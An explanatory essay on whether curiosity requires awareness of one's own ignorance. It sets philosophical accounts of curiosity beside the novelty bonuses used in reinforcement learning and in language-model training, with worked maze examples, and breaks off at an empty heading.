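# Does curiosity require awareness of one's own ignorance? The dispute, and what it implies for simple learning agents

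## What does it mean to be curious, and to represent one's own ignorance?

Curiosity is the motivation to find something out, typically without any further benefit in mind. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, but Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, found no widely accepted definition. They noted that much relevant research goes on under other names, such as play, exploration and latent learning. Philosophers disagree about a narrower question, which is whether a curious creature must represent its own knowledge, or the lack of it. Some hold that it must, while others think curiosity can be a simpler state that an infant, a rat or perhaps a bee could be in.

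An experiment with octopuses gives the dispute a concrete case. Kuba, Byrne and colleagues (2006), in *Exploration and Habituation in Intact Free Moving Octopus vulgaris*, lowered objects into the home tanks of 14 animals for half an hour at a time. Some were food (clams and mussels), and two were Lego constructions, a smooth black-and-white block and a rough blue "snowflake" about eight centimetres across. The octopuses reached the food in about two minutes on average and the Lego in just under seven. They felt the Lego with one or several arms, or drew it under the web of skin between the arms, then let it go and came back to it. Most contacts lasted only seconds. Octopuses that had eaten two hours earlier left a clam untouched for the whole session about twice as often as those that had gone a day without food. Hunger made no such difference to the Lego, which they ignored in only about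 3% of sessions. Their interest also wore off, with 58% of all contacts falling in the first ten minutes of a session and 15% in the last ten. Kuba and colleagues concluded that the animals were not mistaking the Lego for prey.

The desire-to-know view takes curiosity to be a desire to know the answer to a question for its own sake. On this view, an octopus feeling its way around the block wants to know what the thing is. The questioning view, or interrogativism, takes curiosity to be a basic motivating attitude with a question as its content. On this view, the octopus is in a state directed at the question *what that thing is*, and the state moves it to touch and look without involving any thought about knowledge. The two descriptions are interchangeable in everyday speech, but they are rival theories of what is in the octopus's mind.

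### Attitudes, contents and questions

Philosophers usually split a mental state into an attitude and a content. If one person believes that the shop is open and another hopes that it is, their attitudes differ but the content is the same. Believing that the shop is open and believing that it is raining are the same attitude with different contents. In these examples the content is a proposition, something that is either true or false.

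A question is neither true nor false, so it needs a different treatment, and a common one in the study of meaning treats a question as the set of its possible answers. Suppose a chimpanzee hears the second-ranking male of the troop threaten the top-ranking one. The question *who will win* is then the set {the top male wins, the challenger wins}, and finding out means identifying the true member. For the octopus, the set is larger and has no clear boundary: the thing is a crab, it is a stone, and so on. Not every question has exactly one complete answer. The philosopher Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, points out that a person who wonders where she can buy an Italian newspaper needs only one or two places, whereas *who came to the party* can require saying whether each person invited came.

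With Q standing for any such question, the two views come out like this:

- Desire-to-know view: the attitude is desire, and the content is the proposition *that I come to know Q*.
- Questioning view: the attitude is curiosity itself, which does not reduce to desire or belief, and the content is just Q.

The question appears in both, but the desire-to-know view adds knowing. Haziza, who defends that view, reasons that the content of a desire to dance is that one dances, so the content of a desire to know Q is that one knows Q. Since knowing is a mental state, this desire is a mental state about a mental state, which makes it second-order. A first-order state is about something other than a mental state. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, illustrate the difference with a task in which a subject compares two lines. The thought that the left-hand line is longer is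 first-order, while the thought that one is uncertain whether it is longer is higher-order.

"Higher" here describes what a state is about, not what it controls. Carruthers and Williams stress this because they think some researchers on animal minds have confused the two meanings. Attention, for example, is higher than perception in the sense that it controls perception, but attending to a sound does not involve any thought about hearing. The two views can also agree about some cases. On either view, someone curious about what a friend is thinking is in a state that is about a mind, because the question is about a mind. The views differ over the octopus and its block, where the only mental state that could be part of the content is the octopus's own knowledge.

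That extra element matters because the main argument for the questioning view is that creatures unable to represent knowledge are nonetheless curious. *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024) argues that if curiosity is defined in terms of knowledge, then either cats and rats do not clearly have it, or they have a capacity for self-awareness that we lack evidence for.

### Four relations to one's own ignorance

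The phrase "responds to its ignorance" can describe any of four quite different things an animal might be doing.

The least demanding of these states is being ignorant, which every creature is about nearly everything. An octopus resting in its den does not know that somebody is about to lower a block through the lid, and this lack of knowledge has no effect on anything it does.

Ignorance can also cause a creature to act. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a philosophical paper that proposes an alternative to both views, describes how this might work in the chimpanzee. When she hears the top male threaten an adolescent, groups of neurons representing the two possible outcomes become active and inhibit each other. Her experience favours the top male, so the activity for that outcome quickly reaches a threshold, at which point she has her prediction and loses interest. When the challenger threatens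 the top male, neither group reaches the threshold, and this failure makes her look up and watch. She acts because she does not know who will win, but her brain has represented only the possible outcomes of the fight, not her own ignorance.

A creature may instead carry a signal that tracks its ignorance. The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives the example of a cat faced with an unfamiliar mechanical toy. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) retells the example while criticising his account. The toy partly activates the cat's representations of a mouse, a ball and a paper on a string, each linked to its own routine of pouncing or patting. Another group of neurons becomes more active the more these representations fail to match the toy, and it prompts the cat to approach cautiously and investigate. This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, the cat has something the chimpanzee lacked, a state whose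 function is to be active when recognition fails. As a rough parallel, running out of petrol both stops a car's engine and turns on a warning light, but only the light is there to indicate the shortage.

Finally, a creature can think of itself as ignorant. A visitor to an aquarium who reads a label and thinks "I have no idea what a nautilus is" has a thought about her own knowledge. She can have this thought without being curious. Inan (2016), in *Curiosity and Ignorance*, holds that awareness of ignorance does not motivate by itself, and that a desire to know arises only when the awareness arouses strong enough curiosity. In one of Haziza's examples, a person is aware of not knowing how many stairs there are in a university building and does not care at all.

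A creature can be ignorant without having a signal or thought of its ignorance, and it can also have the signal or thought when it is not ignorant. A fuel warning light can come on when the tank is full, and an ignorance signal could likewise fire at something the cat knows perfectly well. People sometimes judge that they do not know a name a moment before it comes to them. Part of the reason for treating the signal and the thought as representations is that they can be right or wrong about the creature's condition, whereas plain ignorance cannot be wrong about anything. The line between being moved by ignorance and carrying a signal of it is less sharp than the examples suggest. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* itself says in passing that when both of the chimpanzee's predictions stall, her ignorance is "in effect" implicitly represented. How much a state must do before it represents something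 is a separate dispute that recurs throughout the debate about curiosity.

### Metacognition and metarepresentation

Metacognition is cognition about one's own cognition, such as registering that one does not know something. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on metacognition, the psychologist John Flavell coined the term in the 1970s. Joseph Hart had already shown in 1965 that people's feelings of knowing reliably indicate whether they will remember something. A metarepresentation is a representation of another representation or mental state. Proust (2019) gives the example of representing oneself as forming the belief "I solved this problem", where the metarepresentation is about the belief rather than the problem. Metarepresentation can occur without metacognition when it is about somebody else's mind, as when a child realises that her brother thinks the biscuits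 are in the tin.

Researchers disagree about whether metacognition requires metarepresentation, and the disagreement is partly about wording. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers complains that researchers use "metacognition" both for processes that monitor and control other mental processes and for processes that represent one's own mental states. He applies the distinction to experiments in which monkeys can decline a memory test. A monkey that still has an image of the earlier picture takes the test, and a monkey that has lost the image declines. A person doing the same task might explain, "If I could recall what was on the screen, I took the test", which is a remark about her own memory. But Carruthers argues that the rule guiding the choice could refer only to the screen: take the test if *that picture* was there before. An animal could follow this rule just by having the memory,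 without representing that it has it.

Other researchers use "metacognitive" more broadly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "dualists", who hold that feelings can convey uncertainty without any judgment about one's own mind, and it lists curiosity among the metacognitive feelings. "Monists" hold that uncertainty is metacognitive only when the subject explicitly judges that she is uncertain. The claim that curiosity is metacognitive is therefore unclear unless its author specifies the sense. Someone could accept it only in the broader sense, which covers feelings that guide learning as well as thoughts about one's own knowledge.

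The same thing can also be represented conceptually or nonconceptually. A conceptual representation applies a category that the creature can use again in other thoughts, as when a hiker recognises the animal on the path as a grizzly. A nonconceptual representation applies no such category. Examples are a perception of one particular shade of brown and a rough sense of quantity that varies by degrees. Carruthers and Williams insist that both kinds are representations, because a perception of a colour is still of that colour even if the perceiver has no word or concept for it.

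They distinguish this from another way a representation can be undemanding. A walker who sees a shadowy shape among the trees and thinks "that might be dangerous" may be thinking about a bear without thinking of it as a bear. Her thought is still conceptual, because it uses the concept of danger. Together, the two ideas allow for intermediate ways of representing ignorance. A cat with no concept of knowledge might register its failure to recognise the toy only as a stronger or weaker signal. That signal would be about the cat's ignorance without representing it as ignorance, or as the cat's own.

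### What a state is for and what it represents

"Curiosity aims at knowledge" can be read as the desire-to-know view, or as a claim about function that nearly everyone in the debate accepts. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* separates the two readings with the case of hunger. Hunger exists because it gets animals to take in nutrients, and taking in nutrients makes it go away. So hunger aims at nutrition in the sense that nutrition is its function. But a hungry animal need not represent nutrition as its goal. It may simply aim at eating *that*, or have an urge to bite the thing in front of it. Nagel quotes a similar example from Carruthers about fear, in which running away normally results in safety whether or not the frightened animal has any idea of safety.

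The function of a state can also be the goal it represents. A hungry patient on a strict diet may want to get enough protein, and think of the goal in those terms. The hunger case shows only that we can't tell what a state represents from its function alone. Curiosity may serve to produce knowledge, and may end when knowledge is gained, while the octopus represents only the block and what to do with its arms.

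Some familiar definitions of curiosity leave open whether it requires representing one's own ignorance. Kidd and Hayden call curiosity a drive state for information, and compare wanting information to wanting food or water. Such a drive could represent information as the thing wanted, or it could just prompt behaviour that happens to provide information. Ivan Pavlov called the way dogs turn towards anything new the "what-is-it?" reflex, but that name also leaves open whether the dog represents a question.

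Suppose an animal can consistently detect whether it has some piece of knowledge and, when it doesn't, acts in ways that reliably lead to gaining it. Haziza sees no reason to deny that such an animal can have states with that knowledge as their content, whatever concepts it has. By a standard like this, an animal whose behavior serves a goal needs little else to count as representing that goal, whereas a theorist who expects a distinct internal symbol for knowledge would require considerably more. A good part of the disagreement about animals is about which standard to apply.

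### Entry conditions for a machine

What a machine would need in order to be curious also depends on the account. On the desire-to-know view, it must represent its own coming to know and be motivated towards that for its own sake. On the questioning view, it must represent a set of open alternatives and be motivated to act in ways that settle which is true. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* offers a third option, the motoric theory, on which a signal of ignorance must directly trigger investigative actions and make them attractive, and the machine need not represent a question or knowledge.

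Simple learning programs are useful cases for applying these conditions. Nagel observes that innate and learned behaviour are hard to tell apart in animals, while a programmer can add a feature to an artificial agent and measure what changes. (Nagel follows the field's custom of crediting such agents with mental states, but allows that readers who reserve minds for living things can treat them as models.) A programmer can also list every quantity the agent stores, but cannot tell from the list what those quantities represent. For example, an agent that learns from reward might receive a bonus for entering situations it has rarely visited, and might keep a count of its visits. The count could represent where the agent has been or how much it has yet to learn, depending on how the program computes the bonus and how the bonus affects the agent's behaviour.

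## What does a model-free agent with a novelty bonus do?

An agent that counts its visits and receives a bonus for unfamiliar places uses reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. "Reward" here means a number the program receives after an action, without implying that the program feels pleasure. The programmer decides when the program receives the reward and how large it is.

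### States, actions and values

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, describe the standard cycle, in which the agent observes its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. The state is the situation the environment is in. In a small maze, the state is the agent's location, and the actions are the turns it can take. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent tries to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the return that will follow from taking it there.

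Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to learn such values. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After every step it revises the entry for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

- Q(s, a) is the old estimate.
- r is the reward that has just arrived.
- s′ is the state the agent has now reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for any action a′ there.
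- γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- The whole bracket is the prediction error: what the step now appears to be worth, minus what the table gave for it before.
- α, the learning rate, is the fraction of that error by which the agent corrects the entry.

Suppose a left turn at a junction leads into a corridor, and walking to the end of the corridor brings a reward of 1 and finishes the trial. All values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first trial, the value of walking down the corridor rises to 0.5. The value of turning left stays at 0, because the turn brought no reward and the corridor's value was still 0 when the agent entered it. On the second trial, the corridor's value is already 0.5 when the agent turns left, so the value of turning left rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. On the third trial it reaches 0.45. Over many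 trials it approaches 0.9, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest value will turn left.

### Learning with and without a model

Even after a thousand trials, the table holds only an estimate of how much reward tends to follow the left turn, with no record of where the turn leads. Q-learning is model-free because the agent learns the values of actions from experienced reward, without a model of how the environment works. A model-based agent also learns which state and reward tend to follow each action, and it can use these estimates to work out the consequences of actions before taking them.

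The two kinds of agent come apart when something changes. Suppose the programmer removes the reward and starts several trials inside the corridor, until the value of walking down it has fallen almost to 0. A model-based agent can now calculate that the left turn leads to a corridor with nothing at the end. The Q-learner's value for the left turn stays where it was until the agent makes the turn again, because only taking an action revises its entry. Nagel describes model-free cognition as habitual and as requiring no representation of the goal, whereas model-based cognition can also be strategic. Rats offer a rough parallel: a learned sequence of right and left turns fails when an obstacle blocks the route, but a rat with a map of the maze can take a path it has never used. (Carruthers also writes of "model-free metacognition", but what is missing there is a model of minds, not of the environment.)

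An agent can contain other learned parts and still be model-free in this sense, as long as it does not choose its actions by predicting where they lead.

### The count bonus

A Q-learner with no novelty bonus learns a good deal about its environment while pursuing reward, and Nagel points out that such agents perform optimally in some environments. They do poorly where reward is rare. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* picks up the first key only once every few hundred thousand steps. Until a Q-learner receives its first reward, every prediction error is zero and its table of values does not change.

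A novelty bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The classic form is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state, or has taken a particular action in it, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β at 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The formula uses a square root because the margin of error of an estimate based on N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is large where the agent has too little data to rely on its estimates. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal learning, because the agent explores too little.

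The bonus comes from a model-based method. Strehl and Littman's 2008 algorithm estimates the reward and next state for every action, adds β/√N to each action's estimated value, and solves for the best plan. It calculates a bonus for both familiar actions and ones the agent has never taken, and the bonus grows without limit as N approaches zero. A model-free agent doesn't plan, so its programmer has to put the bonus in one of two other obvious places.

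A reward-bonus agent receives the bonus as part of its reward. In the Q-learning formula, r becomes r + β/√N, and the agent learns from the sum as it would from any other reward. A choice-bonus agent does not change the reward. When it chooses an action, it adds a bonus to each option's learned value and takes the option with the highest total. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives the best-known choice-bonus rule, the upper-confidence-bound rule. The agent adds √(2 log t / n) to each option's average reward, where t is the number of trials so far and n is the number of times it has taken that option. Since log t keeps growing, the bonus for a neglected option slowly rises until the agent tries it again.

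### Two agents in a maze with two arms

A simple example is a maze with two arms, A and B, and no outside reward in either. Each trial consists of one choice, so there is no next state and the γ term drops out. The learning rate is 0.5, β is 1, N includes the current visit, and both values start at 0. The agent takes the arm with the higher value and happens to start with A.

For the reward-bonus agent, the first five trials go like this:

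| Trial | Arm | Bonus | Value of A afterwards | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |

Despite its reward for novelty, the agent never tries B and keeps returning to A, the only place it knows. The value of A is always a weighted average of the bonuses received there so far, which are all above zero, so it shrinks without ever reaching zero. After twenty visits it is still 0.23. Visiting B would give a bonus of 1.00, more than A will ever give again, but the agent's table reflects only bonuses it has already received.

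From the second trial on, the choice-bonus agent behaves differently. It adds 1/√(N + 1) to each arm's value, where N is the number of past visits to that arm and the extra 1 stands for the visit it is about to make. There is no outside reward, so both learned values stay at 0 and the bonus alone determines its choices. After one visit to A, A scores 1/√2, or 0.71, and B scores 1/√1, or 1.00, so the agent switches to B. Both arms then score 0.71. From then on, neither arm can get more than one visit ahead of the other.

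Two common additions bring the reward-bonus agent to B. One is to let it choose at random now and then. If it ignores its values on 10% of trials and picks an arm by chance, it has a 5% chance of entering B on each trial and takes about twenty trials on average to do so. That visit yields 1.00 and raises B's value from 0 to 0.50. If A's value is 0.23 by then, the agent will prefer B for many trials afterwards. Bellemare and colleagues note that most practical methods rely on such simple randomness. But it works badly when B is many steps away. If reaching B took ten accidental moves in a row, at 5% each, the agent would succeed about once in ten trillion attempts.

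The other addition is to start the values high. If both arms start at 2, which is higher than any bonus, the first visit to A lowers its value to 1.50 and the agent takes B on the next trial. In this small maze a lower starting value also works, because the value of A sinks towards zero and eventually falls below any positive number. With both arms starting at 0.50, the agent reaches B on the seventh trial. But the programmer sets the starting value for every option alike, and experience then lowers it, so B's high value doesn't reflect anything the agent has recorded about B. The method is also hard to use in agents that have a neural network instead of a table. Bellemare and colleagues tried a version of it on five difficult video games. It helped in *Freeway*, but in the other four the agent did about as well as one without it.

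The choice-bonus agent does well in the two-arm maze because everything new is one step away. Suppose instead that a little-visited room lies at the end of a long corridor the agent has often visited. The choice-bonus agent scores only the options in front of it, and the step into the corridor has a high count and therefore a small bonus. Once the reward-bonus agent has been in the room, the γ term passes the room's bonus back along the corridor, just as it did with the outside reward, and the agent can learn to make the whole trip. But the bonus has begun to shrink by then, so the agent's values lag behind it. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, consider this constant need to adjust to a changing reward a basic inefficiency of the approach.

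### Counting where nothing happens twice

A table of counts works in a maze with two arms. In a video game, the state is a screen of pixels that may never recur exactly, so almost every count is zero and every screen seems equally new. The agent needs a measure of novelty that rates a screen as less new if the agent has seen similar ones.

Bellemare and colleagues derived one from a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability it gives to a screen, and ρ′ the probability it gives to the same screen after seeing it once more. If these probabilities came from real counts, ρ would equal N/n, with n the total number of observations, and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

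N = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Seeing a familiar screen again changes the probability the model assigns to it very little, so a smaller change gives a higher pseudo-count. If one more viewing raises the probability from 0.020 to 0.030, the pseudo-count is about 1.9, but if the probability rises only to 0.021, the pseudo-count is about 19.6.

They tested the idea on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings, even though the cars were in different positions each time. It was only a fraction of the real count, so it measures relative familiarity better than actual numbers. They then added a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count, to the reward of a Q-learning agent that used a neural network. The agent remains model-free because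 the density model estimates how common a screen is but does not predict which screen will follow an action.

Burda and colleagues' random network distillation uses two neural networks instead of counts. The target network has random settings that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of essentially arbitrary numbers. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent encounters, learning to produce the same numbers as the target. The bonus is the predictor's error, which is small for screens like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training a predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit was lower when it had trained on more of them.

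Other methods reward errors in predicting the next observation, so an agent using them can get stuck in front of anything unpredictable, such as static on a television. The target network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the bonus does not reward this kind of randomness. Burda and colleagues added the bonus to the game's reward and trained the agent with PPO, which adjusts a policy directly and uses learned values to judge how well the policy is doing. Unlike a plain Q-learner, the agent also predicts the random target network's output for the present screen. But it has no means of predicting the effects of its actions, so its control is still model-free.

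### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test for these methods. The player guides an explorer through a level of 24 rooms full of traps, and even leaving the first room requires climbing ladders, avoiding a creature, fetching a key and returning to a door. After 50 million frames, Bellemare and colleagues' agent had seen 15 rooms with the novelty bonus and two without it. With the bonus, it averaged 3,439 points after 100 million frames, and one run reached 6,600.

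Two years later, Burda and colleagues reported a mean score of 8,152, against 2,497 for the same method without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. One run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. Agents trained on the bonus alone, without access to the score, consistently found more than half of the rooms. Once the full agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began to interact with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. The level has six doors and four keys, and to finish it the agent must save two keys for the last two doors. They report that the agent did this only occasionally, by accident, because the bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh the immediate points for opening nearer doors.

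Both scores have since been beaten. Mhammedi and Cohan report a mean of 196,312 and a best run of 263,111, roughly forty times the human average that Burda and colleagues used. Their method uses the error from random network distillation to help choose where to restart the game, which differs from both uses described above. Many copies of the game run side by side with mostly random moves. When a copy loses a life, the program restarts it from the position of the copy with the highest score, and among equal scores it picks the one with the largest novelty error. A second stage then trains a playable policy from the best sequences. Without the novelty error, the search failed. The method requires saving and restoring positions during training, which an animal cannot do and a real-world robot usually cannot.

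The game is still difficult for agents that learn from one uninterrupted stream of play. Lintunen and Machado's model-free agent, which learns longer routines such as crossing a room and descending a ladder, did better than the three strong agents they compared it with. Humans did at least as well as any of the four.

### Novelty bonuses in language models

Researchers have recently applied the same bonuses to language models. In a common form of training, the model writes many solutions to a problem, the final answers are checked automatically, and the training makes solutions like those that passed more likely. Here the state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or word fragment. Exploration matters because the training can reinforce only what the model happens to write.

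Counting is even harder with text than with screens. *CDE* (2025) reports a failed attempt to sort solutions into cells by their overall meaning and count the visits to each cell. It failed because different lines of reasoning ended up in neighbouring cells. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses coin flips instead. Each time a state occurs, the program flips a set of coins and trains a network to predict the results, scored as +1 or −1. The network's best prediction is the average of all the flips for that state, and the square of an average of N fair flips is 1/N on average. The squared output therefore estimates 1/N without a count. Zhang and colleagues turned this estimate into a bonus for novel solutions, capped to keep it from outweighing the signal for correct answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model rose from 42.2%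 with DAPO, a standard training method, to 44.9% with the bonus.

In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) got a less favourable result from adding a bonus directly. They used random network distillation on the model's internal activity and gave the bonus only for correct solutions, because a bonus for all solutions rewarded novel nonsense. A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 43.4% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 45.6% after DAPO and 45.1% after DAPO with the bonus. Two other models showed similarly small drops. The bonus also pushed scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following slightly below those of the untrained model.

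Punjwani and Goldblum blame where the bonus is applied, not novelty as a signal. In their alternative, one copy of the model, the explorer, trains with the bonus. The program then discards the explorer's wrong, overlong and repetitive solutions and keeps the shortest remaining one for each problem. A second copy, the student, learns from these and then trains for correctness alone, so the bonus never enters its reward. The explorer is still a reward-bonus agent, but it influences the student only through solutions that passed the filter. With the same total number of training steps, the student reached 48.9% after one round. With several explorers and several rounds, it reached 51.8%, whereas DAPO alone reached 47.3% with four times as many steps.

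The two papers used different models, bonuses and safeguards, so they do not settle whether a direct bonus generally helps. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats it as an open question whether pseudo-counts and prediction errors capture meaningful novelty in reasoning. A bonus can also be applied when a language model chooses its next word. In *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026), a small network predicts part of the model's internal activity as the model writes, and the prediction error shifts the scores of the candidate words.

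### What the simple agent stores and computes

The agents in the two-arm maze are small enough to describe completely. The programmer gives each agent a learning rate of 0.5 and a bonus weight of 1.

| | Reward-bonus agent | Choice-bonus agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A value and a visit count for each arm | A value and a visit count for each arm |
| Before a choice | Compares the two values | Computes 1/√(N + 1) for each arm, adds it to the arm's value and compares the totals |
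| After a choice | Adds 1 to the chosen arm's count, computes 1/√N and moves the arm's value halfway towards it | Adds 1 to the chosen arm's count and moves the arm's value halfway towards the outside reward, here 0 |
| Contents after one visit to A | Values 0.50 and 0, counts 1 and 0 | Values 0 and 0, counts 1 and 0 |

Neither agent stores a description of what is in an arm or a prediction of what it will find there. Both keep the same kinds of number, but they use the counts differently. The reward-bonus agent uses a count only after it has acted, to set the size of a reward, and chooses by the values alone. If the programmer reset both counts to zero after the first trial, this agent would still go back to A. The choice-bonus agent would score both arms at 1.00 and no longer favour B.

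## Is curiosity a desire to know?

Whether those agents' visit counts have anything to do with curiosity depends on what curiosity is. The traditional answer is a desire to know. On that view, Aristotle was describing curiosity when he wrote that all human beings by nature desire to know.

### Who holds the view

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, took the view for granted long before anyone defended it. Whitcomb (2010) reviewed their writing on curiosity in *Curiosity was framed* and found mostly side remarks. Richard Foley and Alvin Goldman describe curiosity as a desire for true beliefs, and Timothy Williamson as a desire to know. The two differ because a lucky guesser can have a true belief without knowing. Whitcomb found no argument for either description, although Goldman and others use curiosity to explain why some true beliefs are more worth having than others.

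Many psychologists also include a desire to know in their definitions of curiosity. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, treats curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in her knowledge or understanding. As *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* points out, he also describes the gap as between what a person knows and what she "wishes to know", so his account includes both noticing one's ignorance and wanting to end it. In a 2018 paper that Nagel quotes, Jacqueline Gottlieb and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer call curiosity "the intrinsic desire to know".

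According to *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity*, everyone in the neuroscience of curiosity offers a definition of this kind. That looks like an overstatement, since Nagel finds that some researchers write of knowledge, others of a drive for information, and some of both in the same paper. In 1966 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne had already distinguished perceptual curiosity, which seeks stimulation, from epistemic curiosity, which seeks knowledge. He thought that humans have both and that other animals have only perceptual curiosity. In any case, a definition at the start of an experimental paper is weak evidence about the nature of curiosity, because its author may just be using the everyday word.

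### Haziza's two claims

Haziza argues by dividing the view into two claims. The attitude claim is that curiosity is a desire. The satisfaction claim is that knowledge, and nothing else, satisfies curiosity.

Haziza supports the attitude claim by listing features that curiosity shares with desires. Both move people to act, vary in how strongly people feel them, and usually arise from a perceived lack. Both can be frustrated or satisfied, and satisfying them is rewarding. Anger and resentment share most of these features, but Haziza denies that they can be satisfied in the relevant sense, and knows of no state other than desire and curiosity that has all of them. The simplest explanation would be that curiosity is a desire. But a defender of the questioning view can reply that curiosity works much like a desire without being one.

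Support for the satisfaction claim comes from what people can sensibly say. It sounds contradictory to say "I know who won the game, but I'm curious who won", which suggests that knowing is enough to satisfy curiosity. Haziza uses a lottery to argue that nothing less than knowledge is enough. A ticket holder can have a justified, true belief that her ticket has lost and still be curious whether it won, because she doesn't know. Whitcomb also argues from lotteries, and adds a comparison with hunger. A pill that makes a hungry person feel nourished only seems to satisfy her hunger. Similarly, a convincing wrong answer may end someone's curiosity without giving her what she was curious to find out.

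One can accept both claims and still reject the desire-to-know view, as Whitcomb does. For Whitcomb, curiosity is a desire that only knowledge satisfies, but its content is just the question. Haziza objects that this gets the contents of desires wrong. Ann may want to know what Bob is doing, or she may want to see what he is doing, and hearing about it from a friend would satisfy only the first desire. If the content of both were simply *what is Bob doing*, the two desires would have the same content. So Haziza thinks that the knowing and the seeing must belong to the content. Whitcomb argues that small children and animals are probably curious without having any concept of knowledge, and can answer that curiosity is therefore an exception to the usual rule about desires.

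### The refined analysis

Haziza considers three counterexamples to the simplest version of the view, which equates curiosity about a question Q with a desire to know Q.

Someone who wants to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open only because she needs to refill a prescription isn't curious about it. Haziza therefore requires the desire to know to be intrinsic, meaning that the person wants the knowledge for its own sake. The person can also want it for another reason. A detective may be curious about who committed the murder even though finding out is also her job.

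People can want what they already have, such as their present job. A cook may want to go on knowing her grandmother's recipe, but she isn't curious about it. So if curiosity is a desire, it has to be a desire to *come* to know, to pass from ignorance to knowledge.

In the third case, from the philosopher Jane Friedman, a person seems to be curious without wanting to know. She faces a closed box and believes that learning what is inside will kill her immediately. She may be very curious about what it contains and still say that she does not want to know. Haziza compares her to a dieter who says "I don't want to eat a lot of chocolate". The dieter does want chocolate, but a stronger desire to avoid the calories overrides that desire. Curiosity can likewise be a "some-things-considered" desire, which a person has even if she decides, all things considered, not to act on it.

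On the combined analysis, to be curious about Q is to have a some-things-considered, intrinsic desire to come to know Q. This handles all three cases, but the last repair makes the analysis harder to test. Whenever a curious person sincerely denies wanting to know, Haziza can say that another desire has outweighed the desire to know. The person's behaviour could provide independent evidence of the outweighed desire, for example if she reaches for the box as soon as the danger has passed.

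Whitcomb sometimes checks an alarm clock five or more times before going to sleep, and still feels something like wonder despite knowing well before the fifth check that it is working. If this is curiosity, as Whitcomb thinks, a person can be curious about what she already knows. The refined analysis, that curiosity is a desire to come to know, can allow this if a person can want to pass from ignorance to knowledge when she has already done so. Curiosity would then depend on a sense of not knowing, which can be mistaken, and not on actual ignorance.

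### "Curious to see"

Haziza's newest evidence is the phrase "curious to", which earlier writers on curiosity had overlooked. People say they are curious to try a dessert, to meet an inventor or to see the result of an experiment, and French and Hebrew have the same construction. It makes no sense to say that Ann is curious to see her brother's new flat but has no desire to see it. Being curious to do something therefore seems to be a way of wanting to do it.

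Haziza argues that a person is curious to do something when she wants to do it in order to know the answer to some question. Suppose Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting and goes to see it. A few days later she wants to see it again because she enjoyed it, but she is no longer curious to see it, since she knows what it looks like. If she then hears that the painting alludes to a famous work, she may become curious to see it once more. Similarly, "I'm curious to ask Ann for a ride home" is puzzling until the speaker explains that he wants to find out how she will react.

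"Know" also behaves differently from other verbs after "curious to". Someone can be curious what Ann is doing without being curious to see it, but not without being curious to know it. Being curious *to know* who won seems the same as being curious who won. "Curious to guess" and "curious to be sure" sound wrong, although people often want to guess or to be sure.

These examples challenge the questioning view. If curiosity is not a desire, defenders of the view must explain why being curious to see something always involves a desire to see it. One possible explanation is that a person whose mind is on a question will normally want to do whatever would settle it, and "curious to see" could describe both that desire and its source. Curiosity would then produce desires without being one. Haziza argues that being curious to see something is itself a kind of desire, because the curiosity and the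 desire prompt the same action and begin and end together. But a cause and its immediate effect can also begin and end together.

*Wondering and Epistemic Desires* argues that a person can want to know something without wondering about it, but cannot wonder about a question without some desire to improve her epistemic position on it, such as a desire to understand. This too could be true even if wondering and the desire were different states.

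### Awareness of ignorance

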